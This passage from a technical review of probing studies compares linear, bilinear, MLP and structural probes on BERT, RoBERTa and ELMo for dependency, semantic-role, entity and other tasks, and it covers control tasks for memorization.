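| | RoBERTa | 69.1 | 90.3 | 21.2 | 69% |
| Prediction, English Web Treebank (45,901 pairs) | BERT | 69.7 | 83.7 | 14.0 | 46% |
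| | RoBERTa | 72.5 | 85.7 | 13.2 | 48% |
| Naming, Penn Treebank (54,268 links) | BERT | 86.6 | 93.1 | 6.6 | 49% |
| | RoBERTa | 87.4 | 93.7 | 6.3 | 50% |
| Naming, English Web Treebank (25,049 links) | BERT | 76.0 | 86.4 | 10.4 | 43% |
| | RoBERTa | 78.1 | 87.5 | 9.4 | 43% |

On the Penn Treebank, the MLP probe does well at dependency prediction, scoring 90.1, but the linear probe's 68.9 is poor given that guessing would score about 50. This 21-point gap is about sixty times the tagging gap on the same treebank.

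An additive probe can still beat guessing by learning which words tend to be heads. Verbs and nouns often have dependents, while "the" and commas almost never do. Many of the wrong pairs have a word like "the" as the supposed head, and the probe can reject those without comparing the two words. Averaging the two word vectors makes even this harder because both words get the same weights, so the score also rises when the dependent is a word that tends to be a head. If the vectors were concatenated instead, the probe could set the dependent's weights to zero.

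Results on the two treebanks suggest that the linear probe has reached the limit of what it can express, and that extra data therefore helps it little. The Penn Treebank has 1.8 million training pairs, nearly five times as many as the English Web Treebank. On BERT, the MLP scores 6.4 points higher on the Penn Treebank than on the English Web Treebank, but the linear probe scores 0.8 points lower. The treebanks also differ in genre and relation schemes, so this is only supporting evidence.

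Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe on ELMo picks the right head from the whole sentence 89.0% of the time. To do so, it must score the true head above every other word, so it would also choose the true head over one random wrong head at least 89% of the time. Ray Choudhury and Kalra's test is harder in one respect, because the probe judges each pair alone and needs a single cut-off that works for every word. The language models also differ. Still, it would be surprising if a bilinear probe on BERT scored anywhere near 69.

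We can roughly divide the 21 points by assuming that the MLP would remove 30% of a bilinear probe's errors on BERT, as MLP-1 did on ELMo. The MLP gets 9.9% of the pairs wrong, so the bilinear probe would get 14.2% wrong and score 85.8. About 17 of the 21 points would then come from averaging the vectors and leaving out the interaction term, and about 4 from the MLP's other advantages. Ray Choudhury and Kalra ran no bilinear probe, so their results don't test this estimate. It could also overstate the MLP's advantage, because the MLP receives only the average and so has no direct information about which word is the proposed head. A bilinear probe on the separate vectors would have that information and might beat the MLP.

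The gaps are smaller for naming relations, probably because the dependent alone often determines the relation. For example, "the" is almost always a determiner, whichever noun it belongs to. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) measured how well word forms alone predict the relation, without a language model. Their lookup table gives each pair of words its most common relation in the training data. If the pair is unseen, it uses the dependent's most common relation, and if the dependent is also unseen, it uses the head's. The table labels 68% of relations correctly in English, 67% in Basque, 63% in Finnish, 62% in Marathi and 58% in Turkish.

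Pimentel and colleagues also trained 50 probes for each language and each set of vectors, with zero (a linear probe) to five hidden layers. On naming, the linear probes did almost as well as the MLPs. That seems to conflict with Ray Choudhury and Kalra's results, in which the MLP removes 43% to 50% of the linear probe's errors. Pimentel and colleagues report their accuracies only as curves, so the two gaps can't be compared in percentage points.

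The difference in input may explain the conflict. Pimentel and colleagues predict the relation from a pair of vectors and don't mention averaging them. In "Mary ate red apples", a good vector for "red" would mark it as an adjectival modifier, and a good vector for "apples" would mark it as an object. The correct label for their relation is adjectival modifier, but the average contains evidence for both labels. A linear probe on the average can't determine which evidence came from the dependent. If the two vectors stay separate, a linear probe can use only the dependent's vector.

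### A probe for whole trees

The probes so far judge one link or one head at a time. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, instead tested whether the geometry of the vectors matches the whole syntax tree. The distance between two words in a tree is the number of links on the path between them. In "Mary pushed John", "Mary" and "pushed" are one link apart, and "Mary" and "John" are two apart. The structural probe multiplies each vector by a matrix B and measures the squared distance between the results:

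d(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Hewitt and Manning train B to make these squared distances match the tree distances for every pair of words in a sentence. The loss is the absolute difference between the two, summed over the pairs and divided by the square of the sentence length.

They found that squared distances consistently worked better than ordinary ones. This is because squared distances add up along any path in a tree if each link has its own direction at right angles to the rest. For example, if "pushed" is at (0, 0), "Mary" at (1, 0) and "John" at (0, 1), the squared distances are 1 from "pushed" to each of the others and 2 between "Mary" and "John", exactly as in the tree. The ordinary distance between "Mary" and "John" would be about 1.4.

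The name "linear structural probe" can mislead, because "linear" refers only to the multiplication by B. With A = BᵀB, the squared distance multiplies out to

hᵢᵀA hᵢ + hⱼᵀA hⱼ − 2hᵢᵀA hⱼ

The last term is a bilinear interaction, so the additive-score argument doesn't apply to this probe. The other two terms are squares that Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe lacks. But the structural probe is more restricted in that a single symmetric matrix determines all three terms.

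To turn the distances into a tree, Hewitt and Manning compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Their main score is the undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS), the percentage of correct links the tree recovers, regardless of direction. They also report the rank correlation between predicted and true distances over all pairs of words. They test only on English, using the Penn Treebank test set, and exclude punctuation from the UUAS.

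| Vectors | UUAS | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (link each word to the next) | 48.9 | 0.58 |
| ELMo, context-free bottom layer | 26.8 | 0.44 |
| ELMo, first recurrent layer | 77.0 | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 |

On word vectors that carry no context, the probe can't build trees and does much worse than linking neighbouring words. It also doesn't need many weights. The matrix B can have as many rows as the vector has numbers, but accuracy stops improving beyond 64 or 128 rows. With 64 rows and vectors of 1,024 numbers, B has 65,536 weights, one-sixteenth as many as Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe. A separate matrix, trained to predict each word's depth in the tree, identifies the root word of the sentence 86.5% of the time on ELMo's first recurrent layer and 90.1% on layer 16 of BERT-large.

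Both studies probed ELMo's first recurrent layer on the Penn Treebank, where the structural probe scored 77.0 and the bilinear probe 89.0. The scores measure different things because UUAS, the structural probe's metric, ignores the direction of links, and the bilinear probe doesn't have to build a tree. The structural probe also has a harder training target, because it has to fit the distance between every pair of words, even those far apart in the tree. Hewitt and Manning accept that a deep neural probe would almost certainly parse better, but they wanted to test the strict claim that tree distance is a property of the whole vector space. A gap between an MLP parser and their probe would therefore reflect both the hidden layers and the different training target.

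*Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (2022) extended the structural probe to full parsing without adding a hidden layer. Its probe, DepProbe, adds a second matrix that scores 37 relations for each word. On multilingual BERT, the two matrices have only 126,720 weights. DepProbe builds the spanning tree, takes the word with the highest score for the root relation as the root, points every link away from it, and labels each link from the dependent's vector alone. This makes sense if choosing the label requires little interaction between the two words.

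### Making the distance nonlinear

Replacing the structural probe with a neural network would add a nonlinearity and a great many weights at the same time. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, considered that comparison unfair and looked for a nonlinear probe with the same number of weights. They used a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two vectors as if a nonlinear step had first mapped them into another space. The kernel that worked best was the radial basis function (RBF):

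κ(i, j) = exp(−‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The RBF kernel equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. Any such kernel defines a squared distance, κ(i, i) − 2κ(i, j) + κ(j, j), which simplifies to 2 − 2κ(i, j) for the RBF kernel. The probe still learns only the matrix B.

White and colleagues tested the probe on Universal Dependencies treebanks for six languages, using vectors from the top layer of multilingual BERT and at most 12,000 sentences per language. The table gives UUAS for the linear and RBF probes, and the change in distance correlation when the RBF distance replaces the linear distance.

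| Language | Linear | RBF | Gain | Share of errors removed | Change in distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4 | 61.0 | 2.6 | 6% | +0.020 |
| English | 58.0 | 62.8 | 4.8 | 11% | −0.017 |
| Finnish | 59.9 | 63.1 | 3.2 | 8% | −0.018 |
| Korean | 68.6 | 71.9 | 3.2 | 10% | −0.011 |
| Tamil | 48.5 | 57.0 | 8.4 | 16% | +0.026 |
| Turkish | 58.9 | 61.7 | 2.8 | 7% | +0.006 |

The RBF kernel significantly improved UUAS in all six languages, by 4.2 points on average. Other kernels did worse. A polynomial kernel beat the linear probe only in English and Tamil, and a sigmoid kernel did worse than the linear probe in all six languages, by as much as 24 points in Korean. The improvement therefore depended on the choice of kernel, not on nonlinearity alone.

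White and colleagues suggest that BERT stores some syntax nonlinearly, in a form that suits its own attention mechanism. Attention scales one word's influence on another by the exponential of a dot product of their transformed vectors, which is proportional to an RBF kernel if those vectors all have the same length. The probed vectors come from the top layer, which feeds no further attention, but White and colleagues argue that BERT's skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output, keep these vectors similar to those in earlier layers.

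A simpler explanation for the RBF probe's gains may be that its squared distance can never exceed 2. Words in a long sentence are often five or ten links apart, but the probe's best possible prediction for any pair two or more links apart is 2. Training therefore pushes it towards 1 for linked words and 2 for everything else, which is nearly a yes-or-no test for links. That helps UUAS, which scores how well the probe identifies links, but not distance correlation. This would explain why UUAS rose in all six languages while the correlation fell in three. White and colleagues also give the limit of 2 as a likely reason for the weaker correlations.

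If so, some of the RBF's advantage comes from a change in what the probe learns to do, and a linear transformation with a better training target might do just as well. Earlier experiments on multilingual BERT support this. Training the structural probe with a standard parsing loss, while keeping its lightweight form, raised English UUAS by 11.1 points, more than twice the RBF's gain. The distance correlation was substantially lower, a trade-off the RBF also shows in English, Finnish and Korean.

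Another reason for caution is that White and colleagues' linear probe scored only 58.0 in English, while Hewitt and Manning's scored 79.8 on BERT-base. The two studies used different language models, layers, treebanks and annotation schemes. A kernel that helps on the top layer of multilingual BERT might help less on the middle layers, where Hewitt and Manning got their best scores.

Probes with the same number of weights also aren't necessarily equally powerful. White and colleagues say that their probe is no more complex than the linear one only if the number of weights is a good measure of complexity. They didn't measure selectivity because Hewitt and Liang's control tasks assign labels to word types, while this task concerns whole sentences.

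*Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More* (Pal and Pawar, 2024) simplified the design of the nonlinear structural probe and again found the RBF version more effective than the linear one on BERT. The advantage is therefore not specific to White and colleagues' implementation, but the result doesn't separate the effect of the nonlinearity from that of the limited distance.

### Parsers with and without hidden layers

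Pimentel and colleagues made a cleaner comparison for full parsing. Their probe passes each word's vector through two MLPs, one for its role as a head and one for its role as a dependent, and then combines the outputs with a matrix W:

score(i, j) = MLP_head(hᵢ)ᵀ W MLP_dep(hⱼ)

Here i is the candidate head and j is the dependent. With no hidden layers, this is a bilinear probe. The simple and complex versions both multiply features of the two words, so they differ only in their hidden layers. Hewitt and Liang's MLPs use hidden layers instead of the multiplication.

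Linear probes couldn't match MLPs on full parsing in English, Basque, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish, although they nearly did on naming relations. Pimentel and colleagues take this as evidence that parsing is the harder task. They give no numerical accuracies for either task, so the result confirms only the direction of the gap on ELMo. Hidden layers help a probe find heads even when the probe without them can compare two words. The evidence isn't perfectly controlled, because it compares linear probes trained with a weight penalty with a separate set of MLP runs.

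In *Sort by Structure*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022) used DepProbe, a linear probe, to predict which of several language models would make the best parser after fine-tuning. Among pairs of models in the same language, it picked the better one 79% of the time. The main exception was RemBERT, a multilingual model with 32 layers. It scored low with DepProbe, but after full fine-tuning it beat the other two multilingual models in seven of nine languages. They looked for evidence that RemBERT stores syntax nonlinearly, in which case a nonlinear probe should do much better than a linear one.

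To find out whether the linear probe had missed something, they froze each model and trained a nonlinear parser on its vectors. The scores are labeled attachment scores, the percentage of words that get both the right head and the right relation:

| Model | English | Finnish | Ancient Greek | Chinese | Average of nine languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 74 | 65 | 46 | 58 | 63 |
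| XLM-R | 70 | 66 | 53 | 51 | 57 |
| RemBERT | 56 | 52 | 54 | 39 | 50 |

The averages were calculated from the printed scores. RemBERT came last in every language except Ancient Greek, where it led by one point. Syntax seems to be less accessible to both kinds of probe in RemBERT's frozen vectors, and the model probably parsed well later because full training changed its weights. DepProbe's low scores for RemBERT were therefore not caused by the probe being linear.

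## Semantic roles and named entities

On semantic roles, the MLP probe beats the linear probe by about 11 points, a gap as large as many of those for dependencies. On named entities, the results vary by experiment. The MLP probe leads by 4.3 points on ELMo and by less than half a point on BERT and RoBERTa with one corpus, but it trails by 2 to 4 points on BERT and RoBERTa with another. Of the 17 datasets that Ray Choudhury and Kalra tested, this second corpus is the only one on which the linear probe does better with both models.

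### How edge probing handles the two tasks

A probe for named entities classifies one span, such as "Napoleon Bonaparte". A probe for semantic roles classifies a pair of spans, a verb and one of its arguments, such as "eat" and "strawberry ice cream" in "I eat strawberry ice cream".

Each verb-argument pair is a separate test item, so one phrase can appear several times with different answers. In "Mary persuaded John to leave", John is ARG1 of "persuaded" and ARG0 of "leave". The vector for "John" is the same in both items, so only the verb's vector can change the answer. Because annotators supply the pairs, the task is closer to labeling a dependency than to finding one.

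The probe that Tenney and colleagues built for this format works in three steps. It first shrinks the vector of each word i, using a different matrix for each of the two spans:

eᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = A⁽ᵏ⁾hᵢ + b⁽ᵏ⁾, where k is 1 for the first span and 2 for the second

Separate matrices let the probe take one kind of information from a verb and another from its argument. The second step pools the words of a span into one vector r by self-attention. A learned set of weights w gives each word a score, a softmax over the span turns the scores into shares, and the shares weight the sum:

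aᵢ = exp(w · eᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(w · eⱼ)

r = Σᵢ aᵢeᵢ

For "strawberry ice cream", training could put most of the weight on "cream", the head noun. A one-word span keeps its own vector. The third step concatenates the two pooled vectors and feeds the result to the MLP. If there is only one span, the MLP receives only that span's vector.

The learning rate starts at 0.0001, and the probe is scored on the development set every 1,000 steps. The learning rate is halved after five scores in a row without improvement, and training stops after twenty.

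The word-only baseline (the "lexical baseline" in the paper) is the same probe trained on vectors that ignore context. BERT's come from its embedding table, which holds one fixed vector per word piece. The probe can still combine the words inside a span, so the baseline measures how far the phrase alone goes towards the answer. These are the F1 scores for BERT-base, where "with context" means the top layer's vector joined to the word-piece embedding:

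| Task | Word-only | With context | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 90.9 | 96.1 | 57% |
| Semantic roles, all | 75.4 | 89.4 | 57% |
| Core roles (such as ARG0 and ARG1) | 74.9 | 91.4 | 66% |
| Non-core roles (such as purpose, cause, negation) | 76.4 | 84.7 | 35% |

A name usually indicates its type even without context, so the entity baseline is already high. When Tenney and colleagues gave the baseline just an unordered list of the other words in the sentence, it recovered 20% to 50% of the gain from context on entities, depending on the language model. Among semantic roles, context helps most with core roles, which depend closely on syntax.

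None of these scores measures the gap between MLP and linear probes. Tenney and colleagues describe the MLP as a model of limited power, but they report no linear probe to compare it with. (Ray Choudhury and Kalra mention both a linear probe and an MLP in 2019 work by Tenney's group, but the paper that introduced edge probing has only the MLP.) Even without the MLP, this design wouldn't be a linear probe, because the attention shares depend on the vectors.

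### Semantic roles

Ray Choudhury and Kalra make the missing comparison, but with a simpler input, the average of the verb's and its argument's representations. The accuracies below were calculated in the same way as those for the earlier tasks.

| Test set | Model | Linear | MLP | Gap | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles, OntoNotes (61,716 pairs) | BERT | 73.3 | 84.6 | 11.4 | 42% |
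| | RoBERTa | 74.5 | 85.2 | 10.7 | 42% |
| Entities, OntoNotes (12,586 spans) | BERT | 92.9 | 89.3 | −3.6 | −51% |
| | RoBERTa | 93.9 | 91.5 | −2.4 | −39% |
| Entities, CoNLL-2003 (46,435 words) | BERT | 96.8 | 96.9 | 0.1 | 4% |
| | RoBERTa | 97.0 | 97.5 | 0.4 | 15% |

The gap on semantic roles is far too large to be noise. Its standard error would be about 0.2 points even if the two probes never made the same mistake.

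Much of the role gap probably has the same cause as the dependency gaps, since a linear probe on an average can only add a score for the verb to a score for the argument. Adding scores often works for roles, though, because the language model has seen the whole sentence. The vector for "Mary" in "Mary pushed John" may already mark her as the one who acts, so the probe can read that off without comparing the two words. Adding works less well for phrases like "John" in "Mary persuaded John to leave", where John is the one persuaded but also the one who leaves, so his role depends on the verb. This may be why the role gap falls between the gaps for naming dependencies (6 to 10 points) and those for detecting them (13 to 21).

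If that is right, most of the gap should come from the core roles. "Yesterday" is a time expression whatever the verb, so a score based on the argument alone is nearly enough to label it. Choosing between ARG0 and ARG1 also depends on the verb and the construction. Ray Choudhury and Kalra report one accuracy for all roles combined, so this remains a prediction.

Averaging seems to hurt the MLP too. The probe of Tenney and colleagues, which keeps the verb and argument vectors separate, scores 89.4 on BERT-base, about 5 points above the MLP in the table. The results aren't directly comparable, because one is F1 and the other accuracy, and Tenney's probe also sees the word-piece embeddings and trains for longer. But they suggest that an MLP can score above 84.6 on these vectors. We don't know what a linear or bilinear probe would score on the two separate vectors. Without those scores, we can't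 tell how much of the 11-point gap comes from the linear probe's inability to compare the verb with its argument and how much, if any, comes from BERT storing roles nonlinearly.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained linear probes on a related task, identifying the subject, verb and object of a sentence from a single vector for the whole sentence. The probes were nearly perfect on ModernBERT, EmbeddingGemma and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, except the one for objects on ModernBERT. An MLP could add almost nothing to the near-perfect scores. But the task is easier than role labelling, because the role is given and the probe only has to pick the word that fills it, from 77 nouns or 5 verbs. The results therefore don't show how well a linear probe would do on the 66 role labels of OntoNotes.

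### Entities on BERT and RoBERTa

In OntoNotes, the probe labels spans that annotators have marked as entities. In CoNLL-2003, a collection of news text, it labels every word.

On CoNLL-2003, the gap between the MLP and linear probes for BERT is about the size of its standard error, so they perform about equally. The gap for RoBERTa is about four times its standard error, so it is probably real, but it is under half a point.

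Accuracy over all words understates the gap between the probes, because most words in news text are not names and both probes label those easily. If 80% of the words are not in names and both probes label all of those correctly, a gap of 0.4 points over all words is a gap of 2 points over the words in names.

On OntoNotes, the MLP probe mislabels about 450 more spans than the linear probe on BERT and about 300 more on RoBERTa, gaps of ten and seven standard errors. An MLP can reproduce a linear probe, so its worse results must come from the solution training found or from how the experimenters handled or reported the results.

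Short training can't be the whole explanation. On OntoNotes entities, three passes with batches of 16 spans gave the probes about 24,000 updates. The MLP comfortably beat the linear probe on much smaller datasets, including one where it had only about 1,400 updates.

The MLP may also lose to the linear probe because it overfits. With 18 types, it has about 805,000 weights and the linear probe about 14,000, and there are only 128,738 training spans. If the MLP had memorized these spans, it should at least do well when they reappear in the test set, as most do. But it loses by about as much on the repeated spans as on the rest, which is evidence against memorization.

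The learning rate is a third possible explanation. It was 0.001, ten times the rate Tenney and colleagues used, and could have left the MLP in a poor solution. But the same rate worked for the MLP on CoNLL-2003 and in five of the six tagging comparisons. A bad random start is also unlikely, because repeated runs of each probe differed little.

The reported accuracies could also be wrong. The paper's table of dataset sizes lists 255,133 development items for the OntoNotes entity task, which is the figure for constituent labels. Tenney and colleagues count about 20,000 for the entity task. This mistake doesn't affect any accuracy, but it shows that at least one table has an error in this dataset's row. A misprint in a single accuracy wouldn't be enough to explain the result, because the MLP does worse than the linear probe on both language models.

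Tenney's results are the strongest reason to distrust the negative gap. Tenney's MLP probe scored 96.1 on OntoNotes entities with BERT-base, well above both probes in this paper. Even Tenney's word-only baseline scored 90.9, higher than the 89.3 this paper's MLP scored on BERT's top layer. F1 and accuracy can differ slightly when a probe can give a span no label or several, but they should be close when each span has one correct label. If an MLP is given the sentence's context and still does worse than one given only the words, it probably wasn't trained well.

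The paper shows that a linear probe labels OntoNotes entities better than an MLP does under one fixed training recipe, but not that BERT's entity information is easier to read with a linear probe once both are properly trained. Reporting the training accuracies would narrow down the cause. If the MLP also did worse than the linear probe on the training data, the cause would be poor optimization, and if it did better there, the cause would be overfitting.

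### Entities on ELMo

Liu and colleagues found a gap in the MLP's favour. They compared probes on ELMo with the CoNLL-2003 data, taking the best layer for each probe:

| Probe on ELMo | Score | Gain over linear | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 82.85 | | |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,024 units | 87.19 | 4.3 | 25% |
| Two-layer bidirectional recurrent network, then MLP | 90.05 | 7.2 | 42% |

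The last probe takes the vectors of the whole sentence as input, so its score serves as an estimate of the upper limit. The MLP, which takes one word's vector at a time, closes 60% of the gap between the linear probe and that limit. A small recurrent probe with a linear output did about as well as the MLP, and Liu and colleagues conclude from this that the linear probe "simply needed more capacity" to extract the information. If they are right, ELMo's vectors contain the entity labels, but partly in a form that a linear probe can't use.

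The conclusion is reasonable, but the MLP could also have used its capacity to memorize which words tend to be names, and the experiment has no control for that. The gap is probably not typical of other tasks either, since the experiment included entities because the linear probe trailed the best earlier system by a large margin, 8.5 points.

The 4.3 points can't be compared directly with the 0.1 and 0.4 for BERT and RoBERTa, even though the corpus is the same. On BERT-base's top layer, the linear probe of Liu and colleagues scored 80.64, while the recovered accuracy of Ray Choudhury and Kalra's linear probe is 96.8. Both probes use vectors from the same layer of the same model, so most of the 16-point difference must come from the scoring. The lower figures appear to be F1 over names, the usual measure for this corpus, which gives no credit for correctly labelling an ordinary word as "not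 a name". A small gap in accuracy could therefore correspond to a gap of a few points in F1.

The share of errors removed, which is a little easier to compare, is 25% on ELMo, 15% on RoBERTa and 4% on BERT. Training time may explain some of the remaining difference. Liu and colleagues used the same learning rate of 0.001, but they allowed up to 50 passes over the data and stopped when the development score had not improved for three passes.

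Later work on entities has tended to use one type of probe rather than compare two. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) used an MLP with a single hidden layer of 50 units for both tagging and entities, because a large probe might memorize and a linear one might miss features. This choice is sensible for comparing languages or layers, but the scores can't show how much the hidden layer contributed.

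### Does the number of spans predict the gap?

Tagging and entities use one span and have small gaps, while dependencies and roles use two spans and have large ones. The other tasks in Ray Choudhury and Kalra's collection make it possible to check whether this pattern holds more widely:

- Constituent labelling names the type of a phrase, such as noun phrase or verb phrase.
- Chunking divides a sentence into short, non-overlapping phrases, with a label on each word.
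- Proto-roles describe an argument by its properties, such as whether it is aware of the event, and one argument can have several.
- Relation classification names the link between two nouns, such as cause and effect.
- Coreference asks whether two phrases refer to the same thing, and the pronoun test is a harder version of it.

| Task and dataset | Spans | BERT, linear | BERT, MLP | BERT gap | RoBERTa gap |
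|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constituent labels, OntoNotes | 1 | 71.7 | 79.0 | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| Chunking, CoNLL-2000 | 1 | 92.6 | 94.7 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Proto-roles, SPR-1 | 2 | 70.9 | 82.3 | 11.3 | 16.8 |
| Proto-roles, SPR-2 | 2 | 76.6 | 78.8 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| Relation classification, SemEval | 2 | 56.2 | 65.5 | 9.3 | 12.7 |
| Coreference, OntoNotes | 2 | 70.5 | 85.9 | 15.4 | 14.5 |
| Pronoun test, DPR | 2 | 50.6 | 60.4 | 9.8 | 1.3 |

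The proto-role scores are F1 and the rest are accuracy. The coreference scores come directly from the paper and use a version of the test set with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs. In the original test set, 78% of the pairs don't match, so a probe could score well by nearly always answering "no".

The number of spans in a task predicts the size of the gap fairly well. On BERT, the median gap is 0.5 points for the seven one-span datasets and 10.9 for the ten two-span datasets. On RoBERTa, the medians are 0.4 and 11.7. Predicting a gap above 5 points for two-span tasks and below 5 for one-span tasks is correct in 29 of the 34 comparisons (17 datasets on each of the two models).

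The rule fails in five cases, which come from three datasets. Constituent labeling uses one span but has a gap of about 7 points on both models. SPR-2 uses two spans but has almost no gap on either model. The pronoun test has a large gap on BERT and a negligible one on RoBERTa. OntoNotes entities fit the rule only because a negative gap is below 5 points, and the rule doesn't explain why the MLP does worse than the linear probe there.

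Constituent labels may be an exception because averaging causes problems within a long span as well as between two spans. "Is a global brand" is a verb phrase and "a global brand" is a noun phrase, though they differ by only one word. The longer the phrase, the less "is" contributes to the average, and a linear probe must use the same weights for phrases of every length. An MLP can respond more sharply to the presence of a verb. Averaging loses little information in names, because they are short and their words tend to indicate the same type. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it could be tested by comparing the gap between the probes on short and long phrases.

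SPR-2 is a small dataset on which context hardly matters. With ELMo, Tenney's probe scored 82.1 from the words alone and 83.1 with context. Whether an argument is aware of the event depends largely on whether it's a person, and a probe that adds up scores can detect that from the argument alone. Both probes in the table scored below Tenney's word-only baseline for BERT-base, 81.7, so neither had learned the task well after three passes over 4,925 training pairs.

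The same shortage of training could have widened the gap on SPR-1, where the linear probe on BERT scored 70.9 and the MLP scored 82.3. Tenney's word-only baseline scored 79.2, more than 8 points above the linear probe. The linear probe might do considerably better if trained to convergence, so some of the 11-point gap may come from a difference in how fast the two probes learn.

The pronoun result needs the most caution. The linear probes are at chance (50.6 and 50.8 on a balanced test), and the MLP on RoBERTa is close to it. Tenney and colleagues found the same dataset so noisy that they averaged five runs for each score, with some BERT-large runs in the mid-50s and others in the high 60s. With 949 test items, the 9.8-point gap on BERT is about four standard errors from zero, but an unusually good run could have produced it.

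A more general objection is that the number of spans is confounded with task difficulty. Six of the seven one-span datasets have a linear accuracy above 92, which leaves the MLP few errors to correct, while none of the two-span datasets has a linear accuracy above 88. The small gaps on one-span tasks might come from that ceiling rather than from the lack of a second span.

The linear probe on BERT scores about the same on constituent labels (71.7) and semantic roles (73.3), which leaves similar room for improvement on both. The MLP gains 7.3 points on constituents and 11.4 on roles, or 26% and 42% of the linear probe's errors. The second span in semantic roles therefore seems to add to the gap, but this is only one pair of tasks, and they differ in much besides the number of spans.

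The pattern across all the tasks is similar but less clear when measured by the share of errors the MLP removes. The MLP removes at most 29% of the errors on any one-span dataset, and between 39% and 69% on dependencies, roles, coreference and SPR-1. Relation classification has gaps of 9 and 13 points, which are typical of two-span tasks, but the MLP removes only 21% to 26% of its errors, the same range as on constituents and chunking.

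Averaging the input may lower both probes' scores on relations. The labels include a direction, so "the burst was caused by pressure" and "the burst caused pressure" need different answers, but averaging loses which noun came first. Tenney's probe, which keeps the two nouns separate, scored 78.3 on BERT-base, 13 points above the MLP here. That difference is larger than the gap between the linear probe and the MLP on the same model, so the method of combining the two spans may matter more for relations than adding a hidden layer.

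## Control tasks and the memorization of word identity

An MLP probe may beat a linear probe because it is better at memorizing which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang measured how well probes memorize by giving them control tasks, in which every word form has a random label. MLP-1 beat the linear probe by 21.6 points on the tagging control and by 0.1 points on real tagging. The MLP can clearly memorize far more, but that doesn't prove that it memorized more when the labels were real. The most direct test, on Czech, suggests that memorization accounts for most of the MLP's lead on rare words when the probes have plenty of training data, and for much less of it when they have only a few dozen sentences.

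### How the control tasks work

Hewitt and Liang give each word form in the corpus one random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. For tagging, they draw the label from the 45 real tags in proportion to how often each tag occurs in the treebank, so the control labels have roughly the same frequencies as the real ones.

Head-finding needs a different construction because the possible answers are positions in a sentence, and sentences differ in length. Each word form gets one of three rules, all equally likely: attach to itself, attach to the first word, or attach to the last word. Here is one possible draw for "Mary pushed John":

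| Word | Real tag | Control tag | Real head | Control rule | Control head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | NNP | IN (preposition) | pushed | Last word | John |
| pushed | VBD | NNS (plural noun) | None | Itself | pushed |
| John | NNP | VBD (past-tense verb) | pushed | First word | Mary |

In "John pushed Mary", the words keep their control tags and rules, so "Mary" is still tagged as a preposition. But "John" now comes first and "Mary" last, so the rules attach each of them to itself. This is allowed because the control links don't have to form a tree.

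Grammar and meaning don't help with these labels. To get "Mary" right, the probe has to work out from the vector that the word is "Mary" and recall the label that "Mary" had in training. It can only guess the label of a word form that never occurred in training, which puts a ceiling on its accuracy:

ceiling = (1 − u) + u × c

Here u is the share of test words whose form is missing from the training data, and c is the chance of guessing such a word's label correctly. If the training data contain "Mary" and "pushed" but not "John", and the best guess for a new word is right 12% of the time, the ceiling for the three-word sentence is 2/3 + 1/3 × 0.12, or about 71%. The ceiling for the whole corpus is much higher, because most words in a text are common. Hewitt and Liang don't report it, but one of their probes scored 94.1 on the tagging control, so it can't be much lower than that.

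A probe can only guess the control-task labels of words it never saw in training, but it can often tag those words correctly in the real task because their vectors carry information about context. A probe can therefore memorize every word in the training data and still have positive selectivity.

### Scores with default settings

| Task on ELMo's first layer | Probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
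|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| | MLP-1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| | MLP-2 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Finding heads | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| | MLP-1 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| | MLP-2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The linear probe also memorizes a lot. It has only 1,024 weights per tag, too few to store a separate answer for each of the treebank's many thousands of word forms. But a small number of common words make up much of any text, so a probe that learns those can score 71.2 without learning the rest.

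On dependencies, MLP-1 is slightly better at attaching words by arbitrary rules (93.0) than at finding their real heads (92.3). The bilinear probe scores 82.4 on the control. It has about a million weights and only three rules to choose from, so it can memorize more easily than the linear tagging probe.

Hewitt and Liang's text lists a selectivity of 16.7 for the default bilinear probe, but their table lists 6.6. The table is almost certainly right, because its accuracies differ by 6.6, the same probe has a selectivity of 6.7 in a second table, and 16.7 is the bilinear probe's selectivity with dropout. With the table's figure, the bilinear probe is only about 7 points more selective than MLP-1, not 17, so the contrast between a selective simple probe and an unselective MLP is much weaker for dependencies than for tagging.

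### How the settings change both scores

Each cell below gives accuracy on the real task, then on the control:

| Task and setting | Linear or bilinear | MLP-1 | MLP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, dropout of 0.4 | 97.1 / 67.3 | 97.5 / 93.4 | 97.4 / 94.1 |
| Tagging, very small probes | 97.0 / 64.0 | 97.2 / 80.6 | 97.2 / 81.7 |
| Heads, dropout of 0.4 | 90.4 / 73.7 | 93.8 / 93.1 | 94.7 / 93.5 |
| Heads, settings chosen for selectivity | 91.0 / 83.1 | 90.5 / 84.3 | 92.8 / 89.8 |

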